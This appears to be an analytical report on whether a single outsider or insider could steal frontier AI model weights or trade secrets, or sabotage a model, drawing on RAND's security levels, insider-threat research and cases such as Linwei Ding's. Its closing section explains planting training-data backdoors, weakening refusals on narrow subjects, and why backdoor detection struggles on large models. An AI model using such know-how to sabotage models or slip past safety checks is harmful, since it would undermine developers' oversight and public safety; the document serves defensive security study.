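People who commit violence alone often tell someone about it in advance. Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014), in *Bombing Alone*, examined 119 lone-actor terrorists in the United States and Europe and found that 64 percent had told family or friends that they intended to take part in terrorism. The true rate is probably somewhat lower, since the police are more likely to catch a plotter who has talked.

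We can't assume that percentage holds for hackers. A relative who hears about a planned bombing has an obvious reason to call the police, but a friend who hears about a planned hack may be impressed, or may not believe it. Hackers often talk to strangers who know them only by a nickname. And a thief who hopes to sell a model has less reason to talk than someone who wants recognition.

Timing is another difference. Lapsus$ discussed possible targets in public before attacking them, but as far as is known, the Discord group showed outsiders its access only after it had succeeded. Disclosure at that point can end the misuse of an account, but it comes too late to prevent the theft of a file. Both cases are famous partly because the people involved talked, and an intruder who told nobody may never appear in any record. The terrorism research supports a modest expectation that some lone hackers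 will reveal their plans, particularly those who want status.

Even then, somebody has to take the disclosure seriously. The 64 percent is the share of attackers who told others, and it doesn't measure how many people who talk about an attack go on to commit one. On a forum where hundreds of teenagers boast about breaking into companies, a real plan can be hard to distinguish from the boasts.

### Help and exposure

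Accomplices make an attack more capable but also easier to discover. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about a plan has a 10 percent chance of telling someone who will act to stop it. If eight people know and each decides independently, the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.9^8, or about 57 percent. Real accomplices might be less likely to talk, since they would incriminate themselves and could talk each other out of confessing.

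Getting help from strangers is less likely to expose an attacker than confiding in someone, because a person can learn from a video and rent a tool without telling anyone why. The seller might keep records that help investigators later, but is unlikely to know the target in advance. The attackers who are hardest to notice are therefore those who can get everything they need without confiding in anyone. A contractor who already has access needs less help from other people than an outsider does.

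People who know an attacker personally are often best placed to notice warning signs. In its own investigations, the National Crime Agency mostly found customers of booters and similar services, while schools and local police more often reported skilled offences such as breaking into a network. The agency suggests that teachers and parents see a young person's ability and appetite for risk long before any investigator does. Colleagues may be similarly placed to notice signs in an employee or contractor, although the agency did not study this.

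Attackers' friends can also affect how seriously they take the law. Offenders in the 2017 study rarely discussed the law and usually dismissed the subject when it came up, according to The Independent's *Teenagers require ‘very little skill’ to become cybercriminals, report reveals*. Several said they had not thought about the police until someone they knew, or had heard of, was arrested. News of an arrest can therefore influence people the police have never identified, and official warnings to young hackers may do the same. The effect may be limited, however, since Lapsus$ was back on Telegram within a week of the first arrests.

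## Could one outsider steal the weights of a frontier model?

An outsider who wants a frontier model's weights has to get into the developer's systems, find the file and copy terabytes of data out before anyone intervenes. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) is the most detailed public attempt to judge who could do this. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 "attack vectors", or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. Attackers had already used the vast majority of them, generally against other kinds of target.

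### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts operations into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) by the people, time, money and access behind them. A matching security level (SL1 to SL5) describes the defences needed against each class.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | SL1 likely stops amateur attempts |
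| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access | SL2 likely stops most opportunistic professionals |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access; insiders have fewer resources but significant access | SL3 likely stops syndicates or insiders |
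| OC4, leading cyber institutions | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state support | SL4 likely stops most of their standard operations |
| OC5, the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure built up over decades | SL5 might stop most of their top-priority operations |

The figures are upper limits, and each class can do everything that the classes below it can. Most lone outsiders belong in OC1 or OC2. RAND puts many hobbyists in OC1 and many professional hackers who work alone in OC2. Some people fit neither class. For example, an obsessive hacker with savings could spend a year on one company instead of a few weeks. That person would exceed OC2 but lack the nine colleagues and million dollars of OC3, although AI tools might make up part of the difference. Insiders are in OC3 because defending against them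 takes about as much investment as defending against a crime syndicate.

A company can reach SL1 largely by using modern commercial products and cloud services, but RAND considers this adequate only against the most trivial attackers. At SL2, the company applies the best standard practices everywhere, keeps the weights on servers and off staff laptops, monitors every copy, and pays outsiders to review its defences. At SL3, authorised staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and the company maintains two independent layers of security in case one fails. SL4 has four layers and puts critical protections into hardware. SL5 has eight and cuts the weights off from outside networks except where customers are using the model. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

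The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should include. They disagreed most about SL4 and SL5, which are meant to defend against states, and some doubted that any defence could seriously hinder the strongest states. How to stop a lone outsider is much better understood, though even SL2 is meant to stop only most such attempts.

### How far one person might get

RAND estimated the chance that a single operation of a given class would succeed with each of the 38 methods. The number of methods in each probability range gives a rough picture of the three lowest classes.

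| Estimated chance of success | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 28 methods | 23 methods | 9 methods |
| 20–40% | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| 40–60% | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 60–80% | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| Over 80% | 0 | 0 | 2 |

An amateur has at most a 20 percent chance of success with nearly three quarters of the methods. A capable professional working alone does somewhat better, but only two methods offer more than a 60 percent chance. For attackers with a team or inside access (OC3), that number rises to 13. Having a team or inside access therefore seems to matter more than the difference in skill between an amateur and a lone professional.

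RAND counted a method as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, so none of these percentages is the chance of stealing a model. A complete theft may take several steps. Suppose it takes four, and the attacker has a 50 percent chance at every step. The chance of completing all four is 0.5^4, or about 6 percent. With two independent ways of taking each step, each with a 50 percent chance, the total rises to 0.75^4, or about 32 percent. A company therefore can't make up for a gap in one part of its security by spending more on another.

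The hypothetical target was also an average technology company at SL1, and a frontier developer should be harder to steal from. But each score is for a single attempt, so the chance that somebody succeeds grows with the number of people who try, which nobody outside the companies knows.

The scores are rough expert judgements. Most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the methods, and RAND's researchers rounded their opinions to a conceptual "center of mass". The experts agreed more closely about the weaker attackers than about states. The scores date from 2024, and RAND marked seven of the 38 methods as liable to change very rapidly.

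### Leaks and break-ins

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have become public since. The report did note other breaches at leading AI companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems.

The leaks that RAND counted involved weights that the developer had already shared. In February 2023 Meta announced a model called LLaMA and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, an anonymous user of the forum 4chan posted a link from which anyone could download them. In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of Mistral's models. Each leaker only had to break a promise, while an outsider who wants a closed model has to defeat the developer's security. The leaks are therefore little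 evidence of how hard it is to break in.

A closer precedent comes from NovelAI, a much smaller company that sells AI-generated stories and images. In October 2022, it announced that an intruder had breached its code repositories and that proprietary software had leaked. Weights for its image model were soon circulating online. Nobody has publicly established whether the intruder worked alone, and the model was far smaller than the language models RAND had in mind.

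The most relevant recent case is Fireworks AI, a start-up that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers and was breached twice in October 2026. The intrusions affected some customers' "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The journalist Yang Liang's Chinese report, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026), specifies that the incomplete models were unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers. Intruders can evidently reach weights on a commercial host. But Fireworks linked the first breach to a criminal group and did not identify the intruders in the second, so neither is known to be the work of one person. Nothing in the reports suggests that the unfinished models were frontier models.

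Some alarming headlines concern distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes growing concern among American companies and officials that foreign competitors are building cheaper models this way. The competitor copies some of the model's abilities but never obtains its weights. It has to collect a great many outputs and pay for training, so distillation suits companies better than individuals. RAND gave both of its classes of lone attacker at most a 20 percent chance of making progress with it.

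The lack of known cases is better evidence against some kinds of theft than others. Someone who stole a famous model to publish it would be very hard to miss, so it is reasonably safe to conclude that nobody has yet done so. A thief who kept the weights or sold them quietly might leave no public trace. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A lone outsider is less likely than a state to stay hidden for years, but a developer that discovers a theft has commercial reasons to keep quiet about it.

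The record is also too short to establish that the risk is tiny. If the chance of a publicly known break-in had been 30 percent a year since the beginning of 2023, there would still be a 24 percent chance (0.7^4) of seeing none in four years. The case for thinking the risk is low therefore has to rest mainly on how difficult the theft is and how little most thieves would gain from it.

### What one person would gain

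A thief who wants to use the model needs machines to run it on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone of a two-terabyte model would fill 25 of them. One person could rent enough chips for a few hours, or compress the model and accept some loss of quality. But renting means giving a company payment details and putting stolen property on its servers. Developers also keep their running costs low by keeping the chips busy with requests from many customers. One person would leave them idle most of the time and pay far more for each answer.

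Companies could do much more with a stolen model. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they are running, argues that a competitor could offer one to customers at negligible marginal cost and wipe out the original developer's advantage. To profit from this, a lone thief would have to find a company that had spare data centres and was willing to handle stolen goods. A reputable company would risk ruinous lawsuits. A foreign government might be less worried, but the thief would have no safe way to tell its agents from undercover police.

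Selling the weights would be difficult even with a willing buyer, who would want to test them before paying but would have little reason to pay once they had a working copy. The buyer could also resell the copy, which would lower the price others would offer. Demanding a ransom from the developer has a similar weakness, because the thief can't prove that no copies remain.

Criminals who want to make money from AI models mostly steal access to them rather than the weights. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) summarises a Google investigation into "LLMjacking", in which criminals take over a company's account with a model provider and resell access to it. Some victims ran up charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and at some organisations the total reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access. The thieves needed no chips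 of their own, because the victims paid for the computing. Google describes a growing illicit market in such access. No comparable market in frontier weights has come to light, though buyers and sellers would hide it if it existed.

Stolen access to a model ends when the victim notices, and the model still refuses some requests. Stolen weights would give the thief permanent, unrestricted use, but open-weight models offer that legally and are only some months behind the frontier. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think China's embrace of these models is narrowing its gap with the United States. The thief would lose part of their short lead over open models before finding hardware to run the stolen one or a buyer for it. Stealing the weights offers little advantage unless the closed model can do something valuable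 or dangerous that no open model can yet do.

### Thieves who need no buyer

All of this should discourage people who want to use or sell the weights, but it should do much less to deter someone who wants to publish them, whether for fame or because they believe AI models should be free to everyone. That person doesn't need a buyer or chips, since the people who download the file can supply their own hardware. Uploading two terabytes at 100 megabits per second takes about two days. The person who leaked LLaMA is not known to have earned anything from it.

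Publishing the weights may also be the worst outcome for the public. A thief who keeps them is one more person with an unrestricted model, and a buyer has reasons not to share an expensive purchase. Published weights can't be recalled, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could spread a model without safeguards at scale. Specialists who could never have broken into the developer's systems could then compress and adapt the model for smaller machines.

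The surveys of hackers make this case harder to dismiss, because the lack of a market would hardly deter people who hack more for curiosity or recognition than for money. But there are easier ways to satisfy curiosity than stealing weights. The group that gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview apparently satisfied its curiosity just by using the model. Publishing a stolen frontier model would also set off an enormous investigation, although someone acting on principle might accept that.

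Someone who wants to publish a model's weights still has to obtain them, and strong motivation doesn't make one person as capable as a team of ten. The developers' security is the main protection frontier models have against this kind of thief.

### What developers promise and the law requires

Anthropic says its security is built to stop attackers of this kind. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted measures meant to protect the weights against non-state attackers, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. These limits rely on the file being large. At 10 megabytes per second, two terabytes would take more than two days to copy, which gives the security team time to notice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that the third version of the company's safety policy keeps these protections for its models generally and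 adds insiders to the attackers they must stop. The policy also recommends SL4 for the industry as a whole, which doesn't mean that Anthropic has reached that level.

In April 2026, Google published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. According to a summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new version sets a standard called "Security Level 2+" for models that people could misuse to cause severe harm. The standard adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. On paper, both companies are therefore preparing for attackers much stronger than a lone outsider.

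Other developers promise less. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies, including OpenAI, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers commit to stopping crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. A lone outsider who would accept any capable model could choose the least protected one.

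If a developer meets SL2 or better, one outsider is unlikely to steal its weights, though a rare and persistent expert might. Developers' promises don't prove that they meet that level. Developers also have to keep copies of the weights wherever they serve customers, which *CloakLM* notes often means rented chips in shared data centres spread over many places. The second Fireworks breach began at an outside cloud provider. A developer may protect its own buildings well and still lose a copy that a partner guards badly.

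The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and the equipment they run on, but leaves most of the details to them. A voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including outsiders without state backing as well as insiders. The code exempts a model from these security commitments if a more capable one is already available for anyone to download, presumably because stealing the weaker model would add little danger.

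California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires openness more than any particular level of protection. Developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, which is small next to the cost of training a frontier model.

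The two also differ on how a developer must report a theft. The European code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the loss of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, but stolen weights count as one only if the theft results in death or injury. If no one is hurt, a developer might therefore have no duty under SB 53 to tell the state about the theft. Neither set of rules requires it to tell the public straight away.

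## Could one employee or contractor steal weights or trade secrets?

Legitimate access removes most of the obstacles to theft that an outsider faces. As an invented example, an outsider who must complete four steps, with a 50 percent chance at each, would succeed about 6 percent of the time. An employee who has a login and knows where the file is may only have to copy it out unnoticed, which would succeed 50 percent of the time at the same odds.

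Theft by an employee is hard to tell apart from normal work. An engineer who opens hundreds of confidential documents might be stealing them or planning a redesign, and a company that blocked everything suspicious would also block legitimate research. An insider is therefore more likely to succeed than an outsider, but is easier to identify afterwards because the company knows its employees' names and can often trace what each account did.

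However, few insiders can access the weights. An employee who can only send requests to a model has little more access to the weights than a customer does. The contractor in the Mythos Preview case had roughly this kind of access, and the group used the model but never had a copy of it.

### What studies of insider theft find

Much of the research comes from CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. In *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (2011), Moore, Cappelli and colleagues analysed 48 cases in which insiders took material such as source code and product designs. They described two patterns, of which only the first, the "entitled independent", is clearly a lone attacker. This person feels they own the work they did and takes it to their next job, often after a disappointment such as a refused pay rise. The "ambitious leader" recruits colleagues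 and takes enough to start a rival business or supply a foreign organisation.

Very few of the thieves in CERT's files tried to sell what they took. Most wanted an advantage in a new job or a business of their own, so the lack of a market for stolen weights would not have deterred them. They also mostly took material they were allowed to see, which left little for a security system to block.

CERT's researchers found that more than half of these thieves took at least some of the material within about a month of leaving. A job offer gives an employee a use for the files and a deadline for copying them. The pattern may be weaker than it looks, because companies examine the accounts of departing staff more closely than anyone else's and are more likely to miss files copied years before an employee leaves.

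*Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015) covers a longer period and describes a "critical path" to an insider attack. The path begins with a predisposition, such as a history of breaking rules or trouble getting on with people. The person then experiences a stressful event at work or at home and starts behaving in ways that worry colleagues. In the last stage before the attack, the organisation responds poorly. It may ignore the behaviour or make matters worse with a clumsy punishment. The risk grows as these factors accumulate, but a manager who responds well can still interrupt the process.

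The model is more useful for understanding an attack than for predicting one. It is based on people already known to have done something harmful, including the ten technology workers in *Ten Tales of Betrayal* (Shaw and Fischer, 2005). Many honest people also get divorced, quarrel with their managers and break minor rules. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, one of whom is a thief, and that the warning signs appear in 90 percent of thieves but only 5 percent of everyone else. The company would have to investigate about 500 honest people for a 90 percent chance of including the thief.

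### Linwei Ding and Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, committed the best-documented theft from an AI developer. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied confidential files to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The files described the chips, networking equipment and software that Google's data centres use to train and run large AI models. Nothing in the department's account suggests that he took any weights.

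Reports differ on how much he took. The Justice Department refers to more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets, while Courthouse News Service's *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports a government figure of 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages. The lower page count presumably excludes pages without trade secrets.

Ding was planning a career elsewhere while he copied Google's files. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, and by early 2023 he was founding his own company. He told investors he could adapt Google's designs to build an AI supercomputer. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

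That last download fits CERT's finding about timing, but the files had left Google's control long before. Ding began copying more than a year and a half before he resigned. If Google had reviewed only his final month, it would have found the theft too late to prevent it.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intend to benefit a foreign government or know that the theft would do so. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions on 20 August but upheld the theft convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Most of the prosecution's evidence of Ding's interest in working with the Chinese state dated from autumn 2023, months after he had finished copying.

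Chhabria saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government or that he meant to give it any secrets. The ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), said the evidence suggested only that he came to want to "make money off the Chinese government". Press reports say that a Chinese company was courting Ding when he began copying, but they don't say that it asked him for the files. On this evidence he counts as a lone attacker, but he wouldn't if the company had privately asked for them.

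Ding was not a very effective thief. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding's lawyers argued that Google had lost nothing. MLex (2026) reports that they relied on Chhabria's earlier finding that Ding made no product from the files and seemed unable to get his company started. Plans for a supercomputer are of little use to someone without the money, the engineers and the chip factory to build it. But a well-funded competitor could have used them, and Google could not be sure that none would get a copy.

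On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day short of a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports restitution of nearly $190,000 and a fine of $2,500. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. For comparison, Chenguang Gong, an engineer who stole technology for detecting missile launches, received 46 months, according to the US Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*.

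Ding is appealing the case, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October 2026, the United States imposed sanctions on his business network, covering five entities according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

### Xuechen Li and xAI

The case against Xuechen Li is much less settled. Li, a researcher with a doctorate from Stanford, joined Elon Musk's company xAI in February 2024 and helped to train its model, Grok. xAI's *Complaint* (2025), filed that August, accuses him of copying trade secrets from his work laptop to storage he controlled. The details of the copying given below are xAI's allegations.

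xAI alleges that Li copied the files on 25 July 2025, the day he received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI that was due to start on 19 August. According to the complaint, he tried to hide what he had done and later admitted it in a handwritten note and in meetings, with his lawyer present. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* dates the meetings to 14 and 15 August and adds a further allegation, that Li had changed the password of an account holding some of the files before he agreed to let xAI search it.

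On 2 September 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted xAI a temporary restraining order. She ordered Li to hand over his devices and accounts for up to 14 days and barred him from working on generative AI for any competitor until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its information. Lin found enough evidence for a temporary order, which requires much less than proof that Li stole anything. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that Li's lawyer had accepted that the judge would issue an order but objected that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself in a possible criminal case.

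xAI also sued OpenAI and lost. On 15 June 2026 Lin dismissed that suit for good, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). She ruled that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take trade secrets, or that he disclosed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. The questions OpenAI had asked about his past projects were a routine part of hiring, in her view, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* quotes her concern that a different ruling could expose any employer who asks about a candidate's past work. The dismissal did not decide whether Li copied the files. No final judgment against him, and no criminal charge, appears to have become public.

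If the allegations are true, Li closely fits the entitled independent profile. He would have taken work he had helped create, days before leaving for a rival and without direction from his new employer. Financial need would be an unlikely motive, since he had just received $7 million.

The complaint also shows that having a small, trusted staff is little guarantee against theft. Li was one of xAI's first 20 or so engineers, and his job gave him access to parts of the company's technology at every level. xAI says that it ran background checks, trained its staff in security and had Li sign a confidentiality agreement. None of these measures would physically stop an authorised person from copying a file.

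### Why know-how is easier to take than weights

Both cases concern know-how, and work by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues helps explain why. They study "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. A person can pick up some of these insights from a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at someone's screen. The researchers list 44 ways of obtaining them, in nine categories, and conclude that computer security alone can't protect them.

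Stealing trade secrets can involve copying far less data than stealing model weights. Even at a generous 100 kilobytes per page, Ding's 14,000 pages would come to roughly 1.4 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of a two-terabyte model. He also spread the copying over nearly a year. He would not have triggered a limit on how fast data can leave the company, though such a limit might catch someone copying a model.

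Fewer people need direct access to the weights than need to know the training methods, because researchers must understand a method to improve it but can run a model without being able to copy it. So a company can restrict access to the weights without interrupting most of its research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing up know-how as well, so that each person sees only what their work requires. Their five levels of protection become steadily more disruptive, and the strictest could involve isolated buildings and limits on travel.

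Know-how is also easier than weights to use without anyone noticing. An engineer who remembers a training trick can suggest it at a new company, where it will look like an ordinary good idea. To use a stolen copy of Grok, the new employer would have to run a file that it plainly had no right to, and its staff would know. An employee who wants a better job or a successful start-up therefore has good reason to take documents or code rather than weights.

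The exception is an insider with a buyer willing to take stolen goods. Peter Williams, an executive at the American defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty in 2025 to selling secret hacking tools to a Russian broker. In February 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on the broker, Operation Zero, and its owner (King & Spalding, *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets*, 2026). Operation Zero had openly advertised for such tools, so sellers did not have to search for a customer. If a similar broker offered money for model weights, thieves who now have no use for them could sell them.

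### Thieves who don't want money

Profit, broadly defined to include a better job, explains Ding's case and probably most of CERT's, but it explains leaks of government secrets much less well. Herbig (2008), in *Changes in Espionage by Americans*, found that about 80 percent of the American spies who had begun spying since 1990 received no payment. Some were caught before anyone could pay them, but others acted out of loyalty to another country or for a cause.

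Jack Teixeira, a junior member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had a top-secret clearance for his job maintaining computer networks at a base on Cape Cod. From 2022 he shared classified intelligence, including documents on the war in Ukraine, with a small group of mostly young men on Discord who had met through a shared interest in video games and guns. Members of the group told reporters that he wanted to impress them and keep them informed. He wasn't seeking money or, it seems, political change. Some members passed the documents on, and by April 2023 the files had spread across the internet. The FBI arrested him that month, when he was 21, and in November 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

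Teixeira's case follows the critical path almost stage by stage. His school suspended him in 2018 after a classmate heard him talk about weapons and make threats. At the base, colleagues saw him taking notes on intelligence that had nothing to do with his job. Supervisors told him to stop, but he kept his access and carried on. The Air Force's inspector general later found that several people in his unit knew of his suspicious behaviour but failed to report it fully, and that a full report could have ended the leaks months earlier.

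An AI company might have a similar employee, probably among the people who keep its systems running. They often have wide access but don't share in the prestige of the research, and many belong to online communities where news of an unreleased model would impress people. A screenshot would be enough for most of these audiences, and it's far easier to get than terabytes of weights. Teixeira's friends could read his documents, but few people on a gaming server could run a stolen frontier model. A status-seeker is therefore more likely to leak details about a model than the model itself, although the leak of LLaMA's weights on 4chan shows that some audiences do want the weights.

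Ideological leakers are a more serious worry for weights. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists a huge collection of its documents in 2013 because he objected to its surveillance. He said he had taken his last job to collect evidence. Someone who believed equally strongly that AI should belong to everyone could take a job at a developer to steal its weights, and background checks might miss them because they look mainly for debts, crimes and foreign ties. But an employee who wants to expose wrongdoing has little use for weights, which reveal almost nothing about how a company behaves.

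Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, fits none of these motives. Over about 20 years he took home a huge amount of classified material. In 2016 investigators seized about 50 terabytes of data from his property, though not all of it was classified. His lawyers described him as a compulsive hoarder, and prosecutors never showed that he had passed anything on. A judge sentenced him to nine years in prison in 2019. His case is a warning against relying on a model's size for protection, because a patient insider can remove a great deal of data.

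### How likely is a theft in a given year?

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that each of N people with access to the weights has a yearly chance r of trying to steal them and a chance s of succeeding if they try. If they act independently, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − (1 − rs)^N. If r is 1 in 10,000 and s is 0.5, a company where 1,000 people have access has about a 4.9 percent chance of a theft each year. If only 50 people have access, the chance falls to about 0.25 percent.

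At 4.9 percent a year, the chance of at least one theft within five years is about 22 percent. In practice, employees don't act independently. Mass redundancies, a bitter dispute over safety or a takeover could give hundreds of people a grievance in the same week, so a company's risk would probably be concentrated in a few bad periods.

Espionage offers one real base rate. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) counted 209 Americans involved in espionage and related offences between 1947 and 2015, or about three a year. Roughly four million people held American security clearances in 2017. If that number is typical of the whole period, about one cleared person in 1.3 million became a known spy each year. This estimate is very rough, because the number of clearances has varied and some of the spies never had one. It also excludes spies who were never caught. If nine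 in ten escaped notice, the true rate would be about one in 130,000 a year.

The rate seems much higher in the AI industry, at least for theft of know-how. If 10,000 people at frontier developers had access to valuable trade secrets in each year from 2021 to 2025, which is a guess, then Ding's conviction and the allegation against Li make two known cases in 50,000 person-years, or 1 in 25,000 a year. Excluding Li would halve the rate, and including cases that companies settled quietly would raise it.

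| Basis for the estimate | Yearly chance of theft per person | Risk with 50 people | Risk with 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 1 in 20,000 | 0.25% | 4.9% |
| AI trade secrets, with a guessed workforce | 1 in 25,000 | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| Espionage, if nine in ten spies escape notice | 1 in 130,000 | 0.04% | 0.8% |
| Known espionage | 1 in 1.3 million | 0.004% | 0.08% |

These estimates differ by a factor of more than 50, and none of them measures theft of weights. The espionage rate is probably too low for an AI company, because governments investigate people before granting a clearance and punish spies far more harshly than Chhabria punished Ding, and because few cleared employees can take their secrets to a better-paid job. The trade-secret rate is probably too high, because weights are harder to copy than other trade secrets and less useful to a new employer. For a developer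 where 1,000 people can reach the weights, a reasonable guess is a risk between 0.1 and 4 percent a year, though a developer with poor internal controls could exceed it.

At such low rates, the risk is nearly proportional to the number of people with access, so a company that cuts access from 1,000 people to 50 removes about 95 percent of the risk whether the true rate is high or low. This holds only if the 50 who remain are no more likely to steal than the rest, but they will tend to be the engineers who know the systems best.

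## Could one person sabotage a model or its safeguards?

Unlike a thief, a saboteur doesn't have to get a model out of the company or find a use for it, because the damage happens on the developer's own machines. But sabotage rarely makes money, so a saboteur usually needs another motive.

The difficulty of sabotage depends on the attacker's aim. A lone attacker might want to waste the developer's work, weaken a safeguard, or plant hidden behaviour that appears only in certain circumstances.

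### What each aim requires

The easiest kind of sabotage is wasting other people's work. Deleting shared files can stop a project for days, though colleagues soon notice and backups limit the loss. Interfering with training takes more knowledge but can go unnoticed for longer, because training on hundreds of chips often fails for ordinary reasons. Suppose a team normally has 50 unexplained failures a month and a saboteur causes ten more. Even without sabotage, about 9 percent of months would have 60 or more failures by chance, so the team could conclude very little from one bad month. Ten extra failures would only be a nuisance, though, and a saboteur who wanted to do more harm would have to take a greater risk of discovery.

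Crude damage to a model's weights is easy to notice. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on secret changes to AI systems, points out that developers save copies of a model throughout training and record how well each one performs. They can spot a sudden drop in performance and return to an earlier copy.

An employee with the right permissions can weaken a model's filters or standing instructions in minutes, but the developer can restore them just as quickly. Trained refusals are harder to weaken because the person has to influence the model's training. Routine safety tests would probably expose a model that had stopped refusing altogether, but it would be harder to spot one that had stopped refusing only on a narrow subject.

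Hidden behaviour is the hardest kind of sabotage to plant and to find. A model with a "backdoor" works normally until it meets a particular trigger, such as a phrase. The saboteur has to get harmful material past the developer's checks and into the training data, and the effect has to survive any later training. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an American intelligence agency's research programme on this problem. One family of detection methods looks for statistical oddities in the weights, which is fast but works much less well on large models. Another works backwards to find the trigger. It was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, but it needs far more computing, and large language models accept so many possible inputs that the researchers consider the traditional methods infeasible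 for them.

Even a developer that finds a backdoor can't be sure of removing all of it without harming the model. Reese and colleagues also found that models often pick up similar flaws by accident, from misleading patterns in training data. A developer might therefore find a strange weakness and never learn whether someone planted it. Deleted files, by contrast, leave no doubt that something happened and can usually be traced to someone's account.

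### What is known about saboteurs

Most of the evidence about saboteurs is older than modern AI. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 incidents between 1996 and 2002 in which insiders set out to harm an American organisation, or a particular person, through the organisation's computers. The researchers came from the US Secret Service and CERT, the centre that also studied theft by insiders. They read investigators' reports and court records, and interviewed police, prosecutors, employers and one of the saboteurs.

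Eighty-five percent of the saboteurs had a grievance beforehand, nearly always about work. Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84 percent of the incidents, and 12 percent of the saboteurs wanted respect or acknowledgement. In 92 percent of cases, an event or series of events prompted the attack. The most common trigger was the loss of a job, followed by a dispute with an employer and a demotion or transfer.

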